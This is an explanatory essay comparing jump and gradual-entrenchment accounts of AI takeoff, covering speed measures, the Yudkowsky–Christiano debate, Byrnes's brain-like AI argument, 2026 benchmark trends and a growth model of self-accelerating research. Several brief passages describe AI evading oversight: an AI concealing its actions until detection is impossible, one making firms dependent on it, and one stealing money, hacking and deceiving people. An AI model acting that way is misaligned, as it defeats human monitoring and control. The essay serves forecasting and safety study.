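# Gradual self-entrenching feedback loops and sudden capability jumps as accounts of AI takeoff

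## What the two accounts of AI takeoff claim

AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI powerful enough to determine the course of civilisation. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, describes it as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. There are two competing accounts of how this happens. In the jump account, AI systems become far more capable within a short time, and whoever controls them can then decide what happens. In the entrenchment account, AI spreads through the economy, the state and daily habits in steps that each look modest, but each step makes the next one easier and the whole process harder to reverse.

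### Two measures of speed

Most writing on takeoff classifies it by speed, which is measured in two standard ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), used the clock time from human-level to superintelligent AI. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists his milestones after human level. The first is the "crossover", beyond which the system itself does most of the work of improving it. Later, the single system matches the abilities of all human civilisation, and then it reaches strong superintelligence.

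Timing an AI takeoff requires a starting point, and "human level" is an imprecise one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems working alone have beaten human experts' solutions to an AI safety research problem, while GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. Takeoff could be timed from when AI first beat the experts or from when it can also do those debugging tasks.

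In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) proposed measuring world output instead. A takeoff is slow, in his sense, if the world economy completes a four-year doubling before it begins its first one-year doubling, and likewise an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, which is growth of just under 3 percent a year. A four-year doubling means about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 percent.

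Kokotajlo checked historical estimates of world output for breaks in this pattern and found two apparent cases. In the first, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having previously doubled in 4,000 years or less. The second, which is less certain, falls between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution did not break the pattern. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be very unusual, though the data for the early millennia are sparse.

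Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that the two measures can disagree if capability rises quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys the results. Suppose a company's system goes from human level to superintelligence in two days, but licensing, construction and caution then hold back its use for a decade. World output might well double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's measure and slow by Christiano's.

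### Why gradual does not mean slow

Even if output follows Christiano's slow pattern, the change could feel abrupt. The forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model. It assumes that AI can do any work a person can, so world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as all humans together. If human output stays at one unit, AI output rises from one unit to three over the next twelve months, and total output rises from two to four. At the same growth rate, AI produced a third of a unit one year before the doubling began, a ninth two years before, and about an eightieth four years before. Total output therefore rose from roughly one unit to two over those four years, and it more than doubled once ordinary human growth is included.

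The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though AI accounted for little more than 1 percent of output four years before it matched the entire human workforce. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the one-year doubling would begin when AI produced about an eighth as much as humans do. Total output would have grown by only about a quarter in the preceding four years, so the takeoff would count as fast. The dividing line in this model is near a tripling per year, which is already very fast for anything the size of an economy.

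This is why some people in the debate dislike its vocabulary. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that readers will predictably take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is a long way off, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. When AI arrives is a separate question from how it develops afterwards. Sarma and colleagues observe that even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with very short timelines, may be consistent with a gradual takeoff. "Gradual" means that each stage resembles the one before it, however short the stages are.

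### Speed, continuity and reversibility

Asking whether AI takeoff will be fast or slow combines three questions. Speed is how quickly capability rises. Continuity is whether the rise follows the earlier trend. Reversibility is whether people could return to the earlier state, and how much money, time and output they would give up to do so.

Continuity causes the most confusion, because the word also has a mathematical sense that nobody here intends. As Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out, a continuous function can describe even the hardest takeoff. A model that gained ten years' worth of ability over a weekend would still pass through the levels in between. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, therefore defines a discontinuity as a very large and sudden rise, significantly faster than a projection of earlier progress would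 imply. Whether a rise counts as a capability jump then depends on which trend it is compared with.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents complete successfully half the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, an eightfold increase takes about 21 months. If it happened within one month, AI would be about 20 months ahead of the trend, and that lead is a reasonable measure of the jump. The choice of baseline is a matter of judgement. Sarma and colleagues add that more recent data may show faster doubling, and a forecaster who fits a trend to the recent data alone would treat some increases as normal that count as jumps relative to the longer trend.

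Progress can also be both quick and continuous. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives the example of neural networks that generate faces. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white images, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic ones. No project leapt far ahead of the rest. Each paper made minor improvements on the last and used more computing power.

Neither Bostrom's clock nor Christiano's test measures reversibility. A country could double its output in four years and still be able to switch off its AI systems afterwards, or it could have no one left who can run the railways without them. The imagined cases below show how the three answers can vary independently.

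| Capability rises over | Compared with trend | Return to earlier state | Imagined scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Jump | Nearly impossible | A company's research system builds better successors until one outperforms every human expert. Copies are running in forty countries before any government has met to discuss it. |
| Weeks | Jump | Cheap | A new training method brings the same leap, but the model runs in one data centre and no customer relies on it yet. The company switches it off and loses a month's work. |
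| Months | On trend | Very costly | Ability has doubled every four months for years and keeps doing so. Banks and ministries reorganise ahead of each release, and by the time the systems outclass their staff, the staff have left. |
| Decades | On trend | Very costly | Hospitals hand diagnosis to AI one speciality at a time. After thirty years medical schools no longer teach it, and courts treat an unaided human diagnosis as negligence. |
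| Decades | On trend | Cheap | The same hospitals adopt the same systems, but doctors must diagnose one case in five unaided. When a supplier fails, they take over within a week. |
| Years | Jump after a standstill | Cheap | Fifteen flat years end with a new method that brings, in five years, what the old trend would have taken fifty to bring. Governments license it for trials only and can withdraw the licences. |

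The two hospital cases have identical capability curves but differ in training rules and court practice, so benchmark data would not reveal the difference. In the case where medical schools stop teaching diagnosis, thirty years is ample time to notice a problem, but each year also makes the problem harder to correct. This matters for a common argument in favour of slow takeoff. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes the key advantage of slow takeoff as time to adapt, because people can discover problems and adjust their safety measures before AI becomes much more powerful.

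### The two accounts and their feedback loops

The strongest version of the jump account starts from the fact that AI can learn to do AI research. Once AI systems do most of this research, each generation builds a better one sooner, until years of progress take months or less. Capability then rises above its previous trend inside a few laboratories, and whoever controls those systems (or the systems themselves, if nobody does) can determine the course of civilisation before other institutions can respond.

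According to the entrenchment account, takeoff can happen without a break from trend. Using AI changes the data, skills, firms, infrastructure, laws and habits on which its later development and use depend, in ways that favour more AI and make its adoption harder to reverse. Takeoff is complete when AI determines how the world goes and removing it is no longer practical, even if no single year looked remarkable and no system ever became superintelligent.

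A reader's comment under *Superintelligence 6* gives a small example of entrenchment. The commenter imagines a stock-trading AI whose investments are arranged so that many powerful financial firms would profit from letting it run and face disaster if it were stopped. The effect grows as the AI takes over more of the economy. Such a system would need great skill at trading stocks but no general intelligence. In the comment, the AI or its designers create this dependence on purpose. The entrenchment account makes the broader claim that ordinary purchasing decisions, made for good reasons by people with no such plan, could have the same result.

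Both accounts contain feedback loops but differ in where the decisive loop runs, so finding a loop does not show which account is correct. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a feedback loop as a system's outputs today becoming its inputs tomorrow. It adds that most technologies arguably have such effects and that AI has had them for a long time.

In the jump account, the feedback loop operates within AI research. Chan and colleagues describe how better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems. They estimate that if systems reached expert level in AI research at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

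In the entrenchment account, the feedback loop runs through AI's surroundings. A firm that buys an AI system, reorganises around it and stops training people for the old way of working has more reason to buy the next system. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models another loop, in which higher economic output pays for more computing power and data. This loop doesn't belong exclusively to either account, because it passes through the wider economy but produces greater AI capability.

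*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that positive feedback does not imply runaway growth, because computing power, energy, data, experiments and human decisions may all limit the process. The pace also depends on how long each round of the loop takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the generation time. Until someone specifies it, we can't put a date on a prediction of how capable AI will be after ten rounds.

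Some feedback loops take much longer to complete a cycle than others. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* argues that the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress could be most sudden in software, less so in chip technology and least so in chip production, with time lags in every case. A loop that depends on medical training or legislation would presumably be slower still. Even so, 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that loops other than self-improving algorithms could produce drastic change in five to twenty years without superintelligence.

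### Who has held which view

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about the research feedback loop in the 1960s, and Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later built their case for an intelligence explosion on it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) names the AI researcher François Chollet among the critics, who expect diminishing returns or more basic constraints to prevent one. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the matter in writing in September 2021, in an exchange that *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises as "hard" against "soft" takeoff. Those labels overstate their disagreement. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, both expect an intelligence explosion, but Yudkowsky also expects a jump around human level that does not depend on self-improvement, with the resulting power concentrated in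 very few systems, while Christiano expects a smooth approach and many comparable systems. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither an explosion nor a jump, but he does expect the world economy to double every few weeks or months. More recently, Chan and 21 co-authors, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, judged an intelligence explosion possible on preliminary evidence. The forecasters of the AI Futures Project put it in 2027 in the title of a November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. All these positions concern capability, its economic effects and who holds it. Christiano's gradualism is a view about the shape of the capability curve, not a defence of the entrenchment account. Researchers who warn of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, are closer to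 that account.

### What would make one account the better model

Which account models takeoff better depends partly on what the model is for. If the aim is prediction, the accounts must differ about something observable. The jump account implies that as AI does more of the research, capability will at some point grow faster than its past trend. The entrenchment account implies that removing AI from an office or a hospital will become harder with each year of use, even in years when capability doesn't improve. A rising share of automated research would not prove that a takeoff has begun, because, according to Sarma and colleagues, companies may have to automate more and more research just to maintain the current pace of progress.

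An account of AI takeoff can make accurate predictions without adequately explaining the outcome. Suppose AI comes to determine the course of events soon after a jump in capability, but only because armies, banks and ministries had already made themselves dependent on it. The jump account would correctly predict the timing but leave out this dependence, without which the jump would have mattered much less. A good explanation identifies the causes whose absence would have changed the outcome, which in this case include both the jump and the dependence.

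Sarma and colleagues complain that a forecast of a 20 percent chance tells a decision-maker little about whether any course of action would change it. Under the jump account, decision-makers would focus on a handful of companies and on measures prepared in advance, since Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Under the entrenchment account, they would focus on a very large number of routine decisions about contracts, staffing and training, most of them in organisations that do no AI research. A government might reasonably think entrenchment more likely and still spend more on preparing for a jump, because it would have no time to prepare after a jump happened.

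## The case for a sudden jump in capability

Most technologies improve gradually, so anyone who expects a capability jump needs a reason to treat AI as an exception. The forum post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that an invention typically combines many smaller innovations and works tolerably well without some of them. If engineers can do something well after a year, they can usually do it slightly worse after eleven months. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows. The fifteenth-century arquebus was easier to use and did more damage, but it fired slowly and inaccurately, and the musket and the rifle came later.

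The author allows two kinds of exception. Heavier-than-air flight arrived abruptly, largely because so few people worked on it that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. Nuclear weapons arrived abruptly despite enormous effort, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out. AI now attracts far too much money to resemble early aviation. Anyone arguing for a jump must therefore show that intelligence has a threshold, as the bomb did, or that most of the money is going into the wrong kind of research.

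Many of the arguments appear in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), where Yudkowsky answers *Takeoff speeds* point by point before the two debate in a live chat.

### A missing component

Intelligence may depend on several parts that achieve little until the last one is in place. Yudkowsky gives the example of a chimpanzee brain, which already has perception, a store of concepts, and memory for events and skills, and which would become a human brain with the addition of some capacity for reflection. An AI developer who found the equivalent addition could also run the finished design on a hundred times as much hardware, which evolution could not do.

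Christiano sees no good reason to believe in such a component, and thinks past AI applications have owed relatively little to single key insights. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* illustrates the disagreement with abilities that the AI researcher Stuart Russell considered still missing: human-like language comprehension, cumulative learning, discovering new kinds of action, and managing one's own mental activity. If an AI system had the first three but managed its mental activity badly, Christiano would expect it to be fairly capable, while Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would expect it to be much weaker.

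Language models have since come close to the first item on Russell's list without mastering the rest, and they became useful long before they could run a research project alone. This supports Christiano's view, but it settles the question only for that item. The decisive component could still be cumulative learning or something nobody has listed.

### Unused hardware and data

An overhang is a large existing resource that current methods can't exploit. Suppose a company owns a million chips and discovers a method that needs ten chips to match one human expert. On the day the method works, the company has the equivalent of 100,000 experts. Knowledge can be an overhang too, since a system that suddenly learned to understand language could read every existing book.

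The difficulty is that this argument assumes developers have left these gains unused. Astral Codex Ten explains Christiano's objection by imagining a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap from almost nothing to millions once it did so, but only an unusually careless company would make that mistake. AI companies constantly look for any change that would make their products ten times better, so they should use up each resource as it becomes usable.

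A reply to Christiano in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* is that people can be slow to notice a breakthrough, and the overhang grows during the delay. How much this matters depends on the resource. Successive language models absorbed the written record over several years, so that overhang did not produce a single leap. A hardware overhang might still produce one, because the data centres companies have built for today's models would be available at once to whatever method replaced them.

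### The short distance from chimpanzee to human

Human evolution is the main evidence that a small change in design can have enormous effects. Chimpanzees share about 95 percent of our DNA. Astral Codex Ten notes that the number of neurons roughly quadruples from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human. The second increase led to mathematics and spaceships, whereas the first produced only a somewhat cleverer animal. Humans took about seven million years to diverge from chimpanzees. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period are scaled to the history of AI since 1955, those seven million years become about one year, though Astral Codex Ten calls this comparison forced.

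Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. An ability that nothing selects for can change abruptly when a small modification happens to affect it. AI developers, by contrast, constantly try to make their systems more useful, so usefulness should rise more evenly.

Yudkowsky argues that the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans needs explaining, whatever evolution was selecting for. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet humans gained a huge number of new abilities together. He concludes that some small change to a chimpanzee-like design must open up many domains at once, and that an AI developer might come across a similar change. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* adds that evolution can only build brains through steps that each work, so a gradual path to general intelligence must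 exist, but AI developers don't have to follow it.

The example shows that a jump is possible but not that it is likely, because it is a single case and natural selection works very differently from a company. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the example deserves little weight.

### The last human step in a task

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of human work, and AI can do its share almost instantly. If AI takes over 90 of the hours, ten remain and the project runs ten times faster. If it takes over 99, the project runs a hundred times faster. Once AI also does the final hour, human speed no longer limits the project, so automating the last 1 percent of the work could matter more than automating the first 99 percent.

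Christiano replies that people leave a process gradually. Before a breakthrough needs no human labour, it will need a minute of it, and before that an hour. By the time the last person leaves, that person is improving the result only slightly and is no longer a bottleneck. Yudkowsky considered the argument marginal to his view, but he doubted that it describes how cars replaced horses or how humans dropped out of top-level Go.

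A defender of a sudden jump might argue that any AI that could do two thirds of groundbreaking research could do all of it. Astral Codex Ten doubts this, because in some laboratories interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for certain problems.

How long it would take to go from partial to full automation is thus an empirical question. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that estimates the time from AI able to do 20 percent of jobs to AI able to do all of them. The model counts jobs AI could do in principle, even if companies have not yet adapted it to them. *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff* (niplav, 2024) gives the model's median as about three years, with a 10 percent chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10 percent chance of more than 12.5. A three-year transition would be fast but would not involve much of a jump, while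 one at the lower end of the range could be more sudden.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted in 2021

Yudkowsky's main forecast was that the world economy would keep growing at about 5 percent a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone almost at once. He did not expect moderately capable AI to add much to economic output, because regulation would block its use. He argued that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so a system that designs one in an hour would change little.

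Christiano predicted that AI would become more useful by small steps in one domain after another. When its output matched that of humans, its impact would take about a year to double, and later doublings would come faster. He estimated that the world was then spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected the figures to reach trillions before the process ended. Yudkowsky called that "pretty darn prohibited" by his model. Christiano also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in a single year before any catastrophe.

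Christiano expects weaker versions to matter first, partly because of speed. AI overtakes humans as the main source of AI progress when it is about as fast as they are. If an AI can double its own capability in ten seconds, an earlier version that needed a year should already have overtaken them. Cultural evolution likewise overtook genetic evolution when the two were equally fast, before it was a million times faster. He also argues that anyone who can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world could probably have raised half as much six months earlier, trained one that merely transforms the world, and made extraordinary profits for six months.

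Yudkowsky replied that this assumes investors know which line of research to back. The Wright brothers' work was a tiny part of spending on ways to travel. Many companies were investing billions in better software when a small team at the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Trillions of dollars could go into AI while researchers in a neglected part of the field build the decisive prototype. Christiano thinks AlphaGo jumped ahead mainly because a large laboratory had entered a field of individual programmers, and he doesn't expect that to happen again once the whole industry is competing.

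One of Christiano's forecasts gives Yudkowsky some support. Christiano expected the chipmaker Nvidia to lose its lead and its roughly tenfold markup as competitors caught up. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, to $96.2 billion, according to *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* by Fortune (August 2026). Revenue doesn't show the markup, but Nvidia has evidently stayed far ahead even though its competitors would gain hugely by catching up.

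### Why a smooth metric need not mean smooth effects

Yudkowsky argues that even if some measure of AI rises smoothly right up to the end, nobody knows where on the curve the important effects begin. He compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron produces a certain number of new ones on average. If that number is 0.999, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If it is only 0.2 percent higher, at 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion.

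An AI's surroundings can also create a threshold. An AI that can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators has reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. Once it is certain it can hide everything, it can act, so its behaviour changes suddenly even if its ability to hide improved gradually.

Commenters on Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate had a similar dispute about language models. Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The essayist Gwern replied that no one had been able to tell in advance from a particular perplexity score which abilities would appear at that level. Although the trend was real, it could not be used to predict when a model would become useful or dangerous.

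Christiano responded by asking for a better measure. If perplexity was the wrong one, he was willing to forecast gradual change in jobs, revenue or any current benchmark. Yudkowsky offered few predictions that anyone could check before a catastrophe. According to Astral Codex Ten, the worlds the two men expect look the same until one of them ends. Yudkowsky's forecast is therefore hard to refute, but years of smooth progress don't support it either.

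Christiano named conditions that would move him towards Yudkowsky's view, such as research spending rising from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused for some time to use AI for AI research and then changed their minds. Even without such conditions, according to Astral Codex Ten, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave his slow scenario a 69 percent chance, about four points lower than before the debate.

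### Byrnes and the "brain in a box in a basement"

Steven Byrnes (2025), who studies the safety of brain-like AI, describes in *Foom & Doom 1* what a neglected area of AI research might contain. He believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that large language models lack it, and that no amount of further training or added software will turn them into superintelligence.

Byrnes's evidence for the core is the human cortex, which repeats much the same circuit about 100 million times. The instructions for building the whole brain fit into a small genome. Yet humans learned to farm, do science and run companies without any change to this design, and an ordinary person can learn to operate a new kind of robot in a few hours. He expects an AI with the same core to learn new jobs in the same way, without humans or other AI systems having to adapt it to each one.

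Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card could train such an AI to human level from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. He does not defend this guess in the post. If he is right, tens of thousands of people or groups could build superintelligence once the method became known, and monitoring large data centres would do little to stop them.

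Byrnes estimates that going from the point where the new AI first seems relevant to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. The scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same progress. Byrnes puts the calendar time at two years at most and possibly zero, since a single training run might cross both thresholds. He expects the new method to arrive in perhaps 5 to 25 years.

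The estimate depends on the starting point. Language models can already do a great deal, so a rival method will attract little attention until it does something they cannot. Byrnes thinks most of the work comes before that point. Language models get much of their ability by imitating human text, which quickly brings them to existing human knowledge but gives them no clear way to go beyond it. A brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did by playing against itself. Whatever got it that far would probably take it further. Developers could then enlarge it, speed it up and let copies share what they had learned.

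None of this requires AI that improves itself. Bostrom expressed the speed of progress as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

In most accounts of an intelligence explosion, AI gets steadily harder to improve (its recalcitrance rises), but the effort that goes into improving it (optimisation power) grows faster still because AI is doing the research. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once someone has found the right method, so a small human team would be enough to produce the jump, and AI self-improvement would only shorten an already short period.

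He also doubts that anyone would put the system to use before it became superintelligent, because its developers would gain more by improving it than by selling it. There would then be no warning in world output, and Christiano's four-year doubling would never happen.

### Objections to Byrnes

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes the most detailed criticism in the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects the first versions of a new method to be inefficient and to run on huge clusters. Cutting the computation required from a thousand times that of a human brain to the same amount would take time. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

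Greenblatt also argues that even a simple core may take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain much of how a modern language model works, but researchers took many years to work out what such a guide would contain. And developers could combine the new method with imitation of human text to get useful results earlier. Byrnes answers that imitation would hold such a system back, much as a reflex to repeat a confusing sentence would interfere with asking what it means.

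Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about what board games show. Byrnes stresses that AlphaZero needed little extra work to go from skilled human play to far beyond it. Greenblatt replies that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, and that people had already built fairly strong programs using human examples and rules of thumb. During one training run, AlphaGo Zero needed slightly less than three times the computation to go from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human to a strongly superhuman level takes 30 to 300 times the computation when the system is properly adapted to each scale. Byrnes suggests that language models may be like the older Go programs and the new method like AlphaGo. Greenblatt points out that this comparison implies a world in which language models have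 already automated much human work, which is unlike the unprepared world Byrnes describes.

Another commenter argues that natural selection keeps only changes that help at the time, so the brain's method must consist of innovations that were each useful. If there are twenty, AI researchers might find five, build something impressive, and still need years to find the rest. A reply compares AI research to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. Engineers developed the engine through simpler ones that worked, but someone who copies its parts in the wrong order may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. Researchers who study a finished brain could be in the same position.

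One commenter grants the jump in capability but doubts that takeoff would follow immediately. Robots, chips and power stations depend on long supply chains, and an AI that disrupted human industry would lose its own supplies. Byrnes answers that a superintelligent AI could steal money, break into computers, and hire or deceive people to do what it needs. If the commenter is right, AI would still depend on the human economy for some time, even after a sudden jump.

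Greenblatt gives the extreme scenario about a 3 percent chance. In it, a small team with less computing power than 32 high-end Nvidia chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. He thinks a smaller jump, equal to at least two years of ordinary progress, is much more likely. He gives it about a 10 percent chance of happening before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20 percent chance of happening before extreme superintelligence.

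He also treats the massive investment in AI as evidence favoring a slower takeoff by about two to one. Someone who began with even odds would then give a sudden takeoff a probability of about one third. That seems reasonable, because Christiano predicted heavy spending on language models, while Byrnes's argument is compatible with any amount of it.

### What benchmarks showed in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. After a revision in April, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) put the best AI score at the benchmark's release at 0.50 percent. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reported 30.16 percent for the Anthropic model of that name. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported a best comparable score of 62.7 percent.

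The Epoch Capabilities Index stayed close to its trend. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into this index by estimating how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Epoch gave that model a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's trend of 14 since September 2024. Continuing the trend from GPT-5 would give about 165, so GPT-6 Astra was roughly seven weeks ahead of the trend.

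Both results can be true because benchmark scores change only across part of the range of ability. A model well below that part scores near zero even as it improves, and models well above it all score near 100. Steady progress in between can therefore look like a leap. For example, if the odds of success triple every month, a model that succeeds 0.5 percent of the time in late March would reach only about 4 percent by late May, but about 55 percent by late August.

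| Date in 2026 | Score if the odds triple monthly | Best comparable score |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | 0.5% | 0.50% |
| Late April | 1.5% | |
| Late May | 4% | |
| Late June | 12% | |
| Late July | 29% | 30.16% |
| Early September | 63% | 62.7% |

The tripling rate is chosen to match the first and last scores, so only the July result tests it. Treating the benchmark score as a success rate is also a simplification. Still, the example shows that a score can rise from almost nothing to nearly two thirds in under six months without progress suddenly speeding up in any month.

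An index that combines many benchmarks can't rule out a sudden jump, because it can hide a real leap in one ability. ARC-AGI-3 is the better place to look for a narrow jump. To distinguish a jump from the steep part of an ordinary curve, researchers would need frequent scores from several tests of the same ability at different levels of difficulty.

Single scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages its working memory. On the day of the 62.7 percent result, the ARC Prize Foundation recorded 99.9 percent for the same model with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. This resembles the missing-component argument on a small scale, since changing the harness made the model's existing abilities far more effective. Anyone who compared the March score with the 99.9 percent would therefore credit the model with a gain that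 came partly from the harness.

The index is better at detecting a general jump. On a trend of 14 points a year, a jump equal to two years of progress would raise the score by about 28 points from one leading model to the next. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was 17 points over thirteen months. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* would count a sufficiently abrupt change in the rate of progress as a discontinuity, but a near-doubling of the rate is far smaller than the jumps Yudkowsky and Byrnes have in mind.

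These results are evidence against a general jump among leading models up to September 2026, but much weaker evidence against a later one. The index does not identify the score at which AI could conceal everything it does or carry out research alone, so Yudkowsky's threshold could lie a few points further along an unbroken trend. Byrnes's new kind of AI would not affect the index while it remained an obscure research project, and on his timetable its first published score might already be that of a superintelligence.

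## When AI research that speeds itself up runs away, and when it does not

The best-known description of the research feedback loop is I. J. Good's, from 1965. He imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that his argument assumes this process repeats.

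*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* objects that the explosion may not follow even if AI does all the research, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. AI would then keep improving, but more and more slowly. The outcome depends on whether better AI speeds research up by more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones devised the standard model of this problem in 1995, for technology in general. Let S stand for the quality of AI software, defined so that software with twice the S needs half the computing power to reach the same result. Let L stand for the amount of research labour. In Jones's model,

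growth rate of S = constant × L^λ ÷ S^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to research labour. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. λ is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. At 0.6, doubling their number raises the pace by about half. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as S grows. If β is 0.3, the same researchers make progress about 19 percent more slowly once S has doubled.

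Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to S. Putting S in place of L gives

growth rate of S = k × S^(λ − β)

where k is a constant. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, every doubling takes less time than the one before. If they are equal, all doublings take the same time, and if λ is smaller, they take longer and longer.

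The ratio r = λ/β expresses the same condition in a form that researchers can estimate from past data. When a field grows steadily, r is the number of times its technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. In an automated loop, a doubling of S also doubles the research labour, which in turn brings r further doublings. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

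The following table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.3 (r = 2) | λ = β (r = 1) | λ = 0.3, β = 0.5 (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 9.7 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Third doubling | 7.9 months | 12 months | 15.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.8 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| Ten doublings together | 56 months | 120 months | 242 months |

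When r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the previous one. The doublings take 12 months, 9.7 months, 7.9 months and so on, and their total never exceeds about 64 months. Software would improve a thousandfold in the first 56 months, another thousandfold in the next seven, and without limit before the end of the sixth year. When r is 0.6, the first thousandfold improvement takes 20 years.

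Nothing real improves infinitely, so some limit must stop the runaway case. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, probably no one in the field expects otherwise. The model can still be useful if the limit is far away, because it would describe most of the rise correctly and be wrong only near the limit.

Estimates of r for AI software are rough and fall on both sides of 1. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites Epoch AI estimates of 0.8 to 3.5 for efficiency gains in several areas of AI. It also cites Tom Davidson and a co-author, whose broader estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought concludes that software progress has about a 50 percent chance of accelerating once AI does all the research.

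Even if r is above 1, the acceleration may be mild. Suppose r is 1.2 and β is 0.3, which makes λ 0.36. Each doubling takes only 4 percent less time than the one before, so ten doublings take about 100 months instead of the 120 they would take at a constant pace. The runaway is about 25 years away, which leaves plenty of time for a chip shortage or a change in the law to interrupt it.

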